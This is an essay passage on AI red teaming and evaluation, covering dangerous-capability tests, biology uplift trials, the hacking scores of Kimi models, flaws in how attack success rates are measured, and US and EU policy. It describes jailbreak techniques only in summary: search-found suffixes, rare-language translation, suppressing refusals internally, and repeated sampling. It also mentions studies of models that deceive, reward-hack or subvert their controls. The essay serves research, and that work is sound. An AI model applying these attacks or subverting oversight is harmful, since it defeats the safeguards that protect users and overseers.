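In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, released two months after GPT-4's launch, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) gave an early general account of this kind of testing. The 21 researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and research institutes. They noted that developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxicity, but that few tests addressed risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in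 damage.

They divided the problem in two. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could cause extreme harm. An alignment evaluation measures its propensity to do so, meaning whether it would actually use its abilities harmfully. Their table of dangerous capabilities has nine entries:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- political strategy
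- acquiring or building weapons
- planning over long periods
- developing AI
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is being tested
- self-proliferation, which includes escaping its environment and running copies of itself

Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Developers should consider whether the model refuses only later, when they decide whether the controls are strong enough to release it.

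The testing starts with threat models, since the tasks should cover as many plausible routes to extreme harm as possible. The tasks should also range from easy to very hard, so that testers can watch an ability grow before it becomes dangerous. Testers then try to bring out whatever the model can do by improving their prompts or fine-tuning it, and they test it with and without extra tools. They repeat this throughout development, because they may learn little about the underlying model from a test at the end, especially if the developer has already fine-tuned it for safety.

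Effort matters because a poor result may reflect poor testing. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance, so anyone who had tested it earlier would have underestimated what GPT-3 could do.

Some of the tests don't involve asking the model for forbidden information. In one game at Google DeepMind, called "Make-me-say", a model has to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. The word can be harmless because the researchers are measuring the model's skill at manipulation.

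A bad result on a dangerous-capability test might lead a developer to delay or pause training, build a weaker model, or restrict who can use it. Shevlane and colleagues warned against training a model directly to pass the tests, which they compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The dialogue researchers at Facebook and Anthropic, by contrast, collected failures mainly to train on them. If a developer trains a model to refuse the questions in a weapons test, the score improves, but the model may retain as much information about weapons as before.

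The paper also used the term "red teaming" sparingly, for outsiders' attempts to probe a model's alignment and for security attacks on the infrastructure that runs it. It called the capability tests "evaluations".

### An uplift study in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the team brought 153 people to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

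These models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that catch dangerous requests. The trial therefore mainly tested how useful the models were, although they may still have refused some requests because of their training.

The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus together imitate the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used adeno-associated virus, which laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no methods, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

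Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the models seemed to help somewhat with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked.

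In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with access to a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

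The models may still have provided uplift. The team had expected 40.4% of the people with models and 18.8% of the others to complete the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as a worst case.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks that people do at a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best out of them.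 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That seems right, and it means that an uplift figure depends heavily on the chosen task.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the laboratory trial, for example, slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with a model than without one.

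The term "red team" has also spread to the participants in uplift studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares an unreleased model against ordinary internet access for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable "red teams" of non-specialists. They stood in for would-be weapon makers instead of trying to make a chatbot misbehave, which is arguably closer to the military meaning of "red team" than most harm elicitation is.

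### Testing whether a model can hack

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded. One recent example is a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

According to Forkast, the assessors tested K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The scoring evidently gives credit for partial progress, because K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is what an attacker usually wants. Most of the American models with strong hacking skills achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The assessors also used a simulated corporate network in which an intrusion takes 32 steps, a test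 much closer to a traditional security exercise than a request for a single piece of harmful code.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that a UK institute's independent test also found K3 far worse at hacking than the leading models. K3 had come close to those models on popular benchmarks, so general ability is an imperfect guide to a specific dangerous ability. The number of slurs a model produces is presumably a much worse guide.

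### Kimi K3.1 Pro: less able, not less willing

In October 2026 Moonshot released an upgraded model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published unusually direct evidence of how a developer can reduce a dangerous ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version whose training included that material.

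| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. A model can fail this test because it lacks the ability to attack or because it refuses to. Loss of ability is the more likely explanation here, because Moonshot removed material from which the model would have learned to hack, rather than training it to refuse.

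The difference is especially important for an open-weight model. Users who download a model can strip out its guardrails, as Forkast noted about Moonshot's K3, and the developer cannot take the model back. However, removing the guardrails doesn't give the model a skill it never learned. Somebody with suitable data could presumably train the skill in, but that takes more work than a jailbreak.

Still, the reduction was modest, and the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more later training, so the cuts probably didn't affect whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Some of the improvement may also have come from general programming practice, which is hard to separate from the skill of finding and exploiting flaws.

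Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. Harm elicitation would probably have missed this change, because both versions might have agreed just as readily to write an attack. Someone would have had to run the code to see the difference.

### Where the two tests overlap

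In practice, the two kinds of test use many of the same techniques. A capability tester has to find prompts that bring out a model's best work, which takes much the same persistence and ingenuity as a jailbreak. Open-ended probing can also reveal unexpected abilities. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI's red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols. OpenAI then developed tests of whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read.

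There is a more important overlap when a model is able but unwilling. Shevlane and colleagues included resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment evaluation should check, because a dangerous ability does less harm if attackers cannot get at it. A rough formula shows how the two fit together:

added success = p × u,

where p is the share of would-be attackers who get the model's help despite its guardrails, and u is the uplift for those who do. The formula assumes that a jailbroken model is as helpful as an unguarded one, and that attackers it turns away do as well as they would with the internet alone.

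The invented model B had an uplift of 30 points. If its guardrails stop 95% of attackers, p is 0.05 and the added success is 1.5 points. If somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak and p rises to 0.8, the added success rises to 24 points. Model A, with an uplift of 2 points, could add at most 2 points even without guardrails. Testing for jailbreaks is therefore very valuable for B and much less so for A, at least for this danger.

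This is a good reason for the two kinds of testers to work closely together, but a weaker reason to treat their results as interchangeable. Testers have to estimate p from attempts to get dangerous help. A 3% success rate for slurs is not an estimate of p, because developers can guard some subjects more heavily than others and someone who wants a weapon will probably try more than once.

### How the companies divide the work

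OpenAI uses "external red teaming" for both kinds of test. In Ahmad and colleagues' table of possible subjects, the question for natural sciences is where a model's abilities "meaningfully alter the risk landscape", while the question for violence and self-harm is whether the model refuses. They do recommend deciding in advance "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what", which is in effect a threat model. OpenAI's testing has also included both kinds. Scientists assessed how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, while red-teamers testing its image generators found wordings that got sexual pictures past the filters.

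OpenAI runs a separate set of capability evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in December 2023. The 2025 version covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. It sets capability thresholds at which OpenAI must have stronger safeguards. A red-teamer's discovery can suggest a new evaluation, but a rude reply doesn't affect whether a model meets a threshold, because the thresholds concern what the model can do.

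In 2022, Anthropic used "red teaming" to describe crowdworkers coaxing obnoxious replies out of a chatbot. Its Frontier Red Team, by contrast, has mostly studied what new models can do in areas such as hacking and biology.

In October and November 2026, both companies also brought in outside assessors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team employee-like access and also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

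METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, dealt with one of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list, the development of AI. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. This required access to internal information, which prompting from outside could not have replaced. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusions.

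In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They are mainly assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot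 appeared much more restrictive.

The work by Apollo Research and Transluce complicates the contrast between what a model will say and what it can do. Like people who elicit harmful replies, they study what models are inclined to do, but a model that sabotages its own controls is far more serious than one that uses a slur. The companies and their assessors call this work "evaluation" or "assessment," not "red teaming," in the titles of their announcements.

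## What does a count of successful attacks measure?

Red-teaming studies of language models usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge, human or automatic, counts as having produced a harmful reply. For n requests,

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n,

where J is 1 if the judge counts the reply to that request as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that counts 26 replies out of 520 gives a rate of 5%.

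The cheapest way to judge an attack is to search the chatbot's reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Any reply that contains none of them counts as a success for the attacker. Other studies use a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, or ask a second language model to judge the reply. People can also judge replies, as the graders did at DEF CON, but they are slow and expensive.

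The method used to judge replies can reverse an attack's ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It had the highest success rate of the eight (96%) when replies were judged by checking for refusal phrases, but the lowest (2.7%) when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

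### Seventy-six papers and eight judges

To see how researchers decide what is harmful, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming text-based models in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 let the judging model decide what was harmful (some papers did both). Anthropic's 2022 study also left "harmful" undefined, but did so deliberately and explained why.

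The team then ran an experiment in which different judges scored the same replies. The requests were the 520 in AdvBench, the test set the reviewed papers reused most often. The targets were two of Meta's chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The first attack added a string of characters, found by computer search, to the end of each request. The study's first author labelled all 1,040 replies to this attack, and eight automatic judges also scored them.

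| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed, of the annotator's 48 successes | Counted, but not by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
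| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The rates range fourfold, from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges rejected 918 replies and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the annotator's 48 successes, so the disagreement was concentrated on the replies that determine the rate.

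Two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated it less than half as vulnerable. The annotator found little difference. HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly ones that produced fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool, which was given only the reply, flagged 32 refusals by Llama 3, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or other weapons. A researcher using either tool alone could have wrongly concluded that one model was much safer. The other six judges, however, put the models within a point of each other, and HarmBench's gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

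A rate can also be right by accident. GPT-4o with the 1-to-5 scale counted 48 successes, as many as the annotator, but 16 of them were replies the annotator had not counted. OpenAI's tool counted 58, but only 13 of those were among the annotator's 48. The rate also depends on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more on the 1-to-5 scale gave 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

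The judges still agreed when the difference between attacks was large. They all ranked the team's second attack, which altered the models internally to suppress refusals, far above the first. The second attack's success rates ranged from 66% to 97%, depending on the judge and the model.

The study's most serious limit is that the human figures come from one person, who also wrote the labelling rules. With only 48 successes, a second annotator who disagreed about a dozen replies could change which judge looks best, so Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates don't show how safe current chatbots are. A newer judge might also do better than GPT-4o. The requests were all in English and came from one test set. The review covered papers in major academic venues that called their work red teaming,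 which leaves out most company reports.

### Jokes and weapons in one score

Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal, and some came from judges assessing different things. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) from consequence (whether the reply could cause harm).

When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. This complied with the request in a way, but the story would deceive nobody. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's tool flagged it for violence, while HarmBench and GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody and did not flag it.

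The annotator's rule depended on how serious the request was. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, a reply succeeded if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news, defamation and insults, the reply had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes failed. Under this rule a useless set of bomb instructions is a success and a silly headline is not. (One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then supplied a recipe for sauce, which the annotator marked as a failure.)

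That is a sensible way to label replies, since a model willing to help with a bomb is worrying even when it gets the chemistry wrong. But adding up the labels counts every success equally. In a rate based on 520 requests, each success adds 0.19 percentage points, so a one-point rise could mean five more believable fake reviews or five more sets of weapon instructions. The rate also can't measure uplift, because nobody tried the instructions.

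Judging an output's consequences also takes knowledge that an annotator may lack. For example, an annotator who could tell whether code would probably run might still believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *A Coin Flip for Safety* by judging compliance alone. They counted a reply as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the resulting code would not run or the model presented the answer as fiction. This rule is easier to apply consistently, but it could count a joke as harmful when the other rule would not.

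### How well automatic judges match people

Schwinn and colleagues compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two smaller sets of labelled replies, and the best, JADES, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each.

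The HarmBench classifier was the only judge used in both studies. It agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set, but only 45% of the time on one group of replies in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. How the replies were chosen probably explains much of the gap. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy refusals. They then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would score 50%. In Mu's second set, a judge that called every reply a failure would have scored 78%.

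Good automatic judges exist, but a judge with high accuracy can still give a misleading success rate. In Mu's second set, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, yet more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures. Such mistakes are especially likely to inflate the success rates of attacks that try many times, because one false alarm is enough for the attack to count as a success. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that generates many replies and keeps the most harmful one looked strongest, but came last once they corrected for false alarms.

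### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and their colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

A published comparison of two attacks on a version of Llama 2 fails the first condition. One attack, which varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, scored 89%. The other, the character-string attack that Wan and colleagues also used, scored 31%. But the first had 392 replies to each request and needed only one of them to succeed, whereas the second had a single reply. If each reply has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K tries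 is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing these two figures to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

With the model's output set to be highly random, 83% of plain requests with no jailbreak succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. Different judges scored the two results, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack can come from the number of attempts.

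It is still reasonable to count the best of many tries, because a real attacker can ask again and a developer needs to know what happens then. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to Llama 2 once, their stricter judge counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. Both figures are useful, as long as nobody compares one model's single-try figure with another model's 100-try figure.

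The second condition concerns the requests and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests that AI companies' policies supposedly forbid. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. They considered seven borderline and two clearly permitted. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence of a weakness in OpenAI's models.

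A judge's errors cause a subtler problem. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts. On average,

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a).

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it, so using the same judge for both systems does not guarantee that their measured rates are comparable. A team that has measured t and f on hand-labelled replies can correct for this by solving the equation for a. However, Chouldechova and colleagues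 found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model.

### How practitioners choose requests and categories

A count of successful attacks depends as much on the requests as on the judge, and researchers often take the requests from earlier work. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own and ten had reused existing ones. Some took whatever was available. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with those papers but also carried over their idea of harm.

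People who reused data still chose which items to include. One sampled mostly requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities was "not as severe as illegal activities". Another removed 100 copyright requests from a well-known set because he disagreed with its makers' labels. Someone who built a dataset about stigmas kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Each decision is defensible, but each changes the final percentage, and a reader who sees only the percentage would not know about these choices.

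Repetition in the data has a similar effect. One interviewee found that many of the harmful actions in a popular dataset were the same action reworded. If a model is vulnerable on that action, each rewording can count as another successful attack.

The interviewees often found it hard to decide what was harmful. They were unsure whether reciting an Ed Sheeran song violated copyright, or how to treat questions about smoking cannabis when the law differs between countries. One pointed out that it takes a professional to judge instructions for poison gas. Yet none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, and 19 tested only single requests, although real users hold conversations.

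These interviews describe academic practice better than industry practice. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. The interview study and the review of 76 papers have the same two lead authors, so they are not fully independent evidence that researchers inherit their definitions of harm.

### What the counts are good for

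One verified successful attack proves that a failure is possible, however rarely such attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism, since a team looking for unexpected failures doesn't need to estimate how common they are.

Counts can also track changes between versions of a model if the requests, the number of tries and the judge stay the same. A judge that is somewhat too strict or too lenient can still detect a change, as long as its errors stay about the same from one version to the next. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor, category by category, and found statistically significant differences only in gore and disallowed sexual content. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that they no longer worked, much as a security team checks that a repair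 has held.

Such figures don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to see a harmful reply. OpenAI built its current test set from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average use. It introduced the set because models were scoring so well on the older tests that they left little room to measure progress.

A fixed test can also stop working unnoticed if its requests end up in a new model's training data. The success rate could then fall even though the model is just as vulnerable to other requests.

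## What did the broad meaning do in law and politics?

In July 2023, three weeks before the contest at DEF CON, seven AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, and red-teaming was the first. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to test every major new model that was more powerful than anything already released. They promised "significant attention" to five subjects:

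- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop
- hacking
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The first four mostly concern what a model can do. Discrimination can also concern this, for example when a system ranks job applicants, but in a chatbot it usually shows up in the replies.

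People focused on the parts of the list they cared about. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* welcomed a promise to red-team "dangerous capabilities (bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on)". A month later, Shivaram's (2023) *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* presented the DEF CON contest to NPR's audience as an effort against bias. It opens with Kelsey Davis, the founder of a Tulsa technology company, who was elated to see blatant racism on her screen. A reader could reasonably have concluded from these accounts that red-teaming meant either testing for bioweapons or catching racist chatbots.

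A company could have kept the promise with very little work. The text called for independent experts and a published report, but it set no minimum amount of testing and no required result. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the text also didn't explain how the findings would affect a decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would see the final version. The July text exempted models no more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company was no longer exempt just because it trailed OpenAI.

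### The industry's definition

The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to settle what the companies had promised. It acknowledged "a lack of clarity" about the term and defined red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The definition covers the dangerous-capability tests, harm elicitation and ordinary security work that members were doing, but doesn't distinguish among them.

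The forum's four case studies are similarly varied. Microsoft had more than 20 specialists explore GPT-4 without any Microsoft safeguards, then more than 50 test the Bing chatbot built on it, in weekly rounds. Google DeepMind contributed its 2022 experiment in which one language model provoked another into offensive replies. (The forum overstated the result by treating about 500,000 test questions as successful, when only a small share were.)

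Anthropic's case was a dangerous-capability test. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. The company first worked out with experts which threats mattered, which obstacles an attacker would face and which tasks would show that a model could overcome them. It taught the experts to jailbreak the model and gave them a version without the monitoring used on its public products. Anthropic noted that a single alarming output isn't enough to cause real-world harm.

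### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. NIST's glossary uses the same wording. The order adds that dedicated teams "most often" do this with adversarial methods, looking for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

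Under the definition, teams only "most often" use adversarial methods, so a test with no adversary still qualifies. The list of flaws is open-ended because it begins with "such as". The definition also doesn't require a protected asset, a realistic attack or a report to anyone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* noted almost at once that the definition was broader than security and did not necessarily involve an attack.

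The rest of the order was more precise.

| Part of the order | Who it concerned | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Anyone applying the order | Harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations, misuse |
| Reporting duty | Developers of potential "dual-use foundation models" | Biological weapons, software flaws and exploits, influencing "real or virtual events", self-replication |
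| Advice on generative AI | Federal agencies | Red-teaming in one item; tests for discriminatory, misleading or inflammatory outputs in the next |

A dual-use foundation model was a large, general model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave examples such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition was based on capability, so a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

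The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law about national defence, and did not cover discriminatory outputs. Its only ambiguous phrase, about influencing "real or virtual events", might have meant software agents operating machinery, propaganda campaigns, or both.

Attempts to elicit racist jokes would have counted as red-teaming under the order's definition, but they would not have met the duty to report test results on dangers such as biological weapons. A company may not have needed to run weapons tests either. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the listed dangers, so a company that had conducted none apparently had no results to report. It would still have had to disclose its training plans and how it protected its model from theft. But if it had tested only for racist jokes,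 it could have truthfully told the public that it had red-teamed its model under the order's definition.

Feffer and Sinha counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order and called the practice "strikingly vague" when described this generally. They asked which risks it could catch, who should take part, how to report the findings, and whether it was enough by itself to judge a model safe. They examined six well-known exercises and found that the organisers of only three had published examples of harmful behaviour. They doubted that such a loosely defined practice could support regulation.

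### From the order to NIST's guidance

The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming, especially of dual-use models. NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, known as AI 600-1, came out in July 2024. It is voluntary and lists 12 risks, including information about weapons, hateful content, harmful bias and threats to "information integrity", such as disinformation. It therefore covers the risks of both nerve agents and abusive language, much as OpenAI's list for GPT-4 did.

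A second guide, AI 800-1, dealt with the misuse of dual-use models, for example to develop weapons or hack computers. NIST published its second draft in January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The draft repeated the order's definition of red-teaming, so a guide about severe misuse defined its main testing method partly in terms of "discriminatory outputs". This had little practical effect on the testing, but critics later found the definition useful.

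### The EU's duty of adversarial testing

The European Union's AI Act partly avoids the problem of the name. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. An annex on the records developers must keep gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing.

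The EU AI Act covers nearly as broad a range of risks as the American texts. Its systemic risks can involve public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists examples such as lower barriers to weapons development, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves, in language that closely follows the companies' commitments to the White House. It then adds bias, discrimination and disinformation.

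The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 is narrower in its main requirements, which a developer couldn't meet just by reporting how often its chatbot had insulted someone. Developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, which can include threats to fundamental rights.

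The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

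Enforcement can establish that a company has tested its model, but not that the model is safe. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare the problem to checking ordinary software, where even a simple program can have too many possible paths to test. Testers have to predict a model's future behaviour from a small sample of its replies. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the EU and the Biden administration demanded guarantees that no available method could provide, and that companies responded with practices that mainly reassure people. This seems a little harsh on testing that leads to repairs, but it is a fair warning against relying too much on a certificate of adversarial testing.

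### Revocation and the censorship charge

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148 listed it among 78 orders and memoranda to be rescinded, with no separate explanation. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 called for AI systems free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. None of the three texts mentions red teaming.

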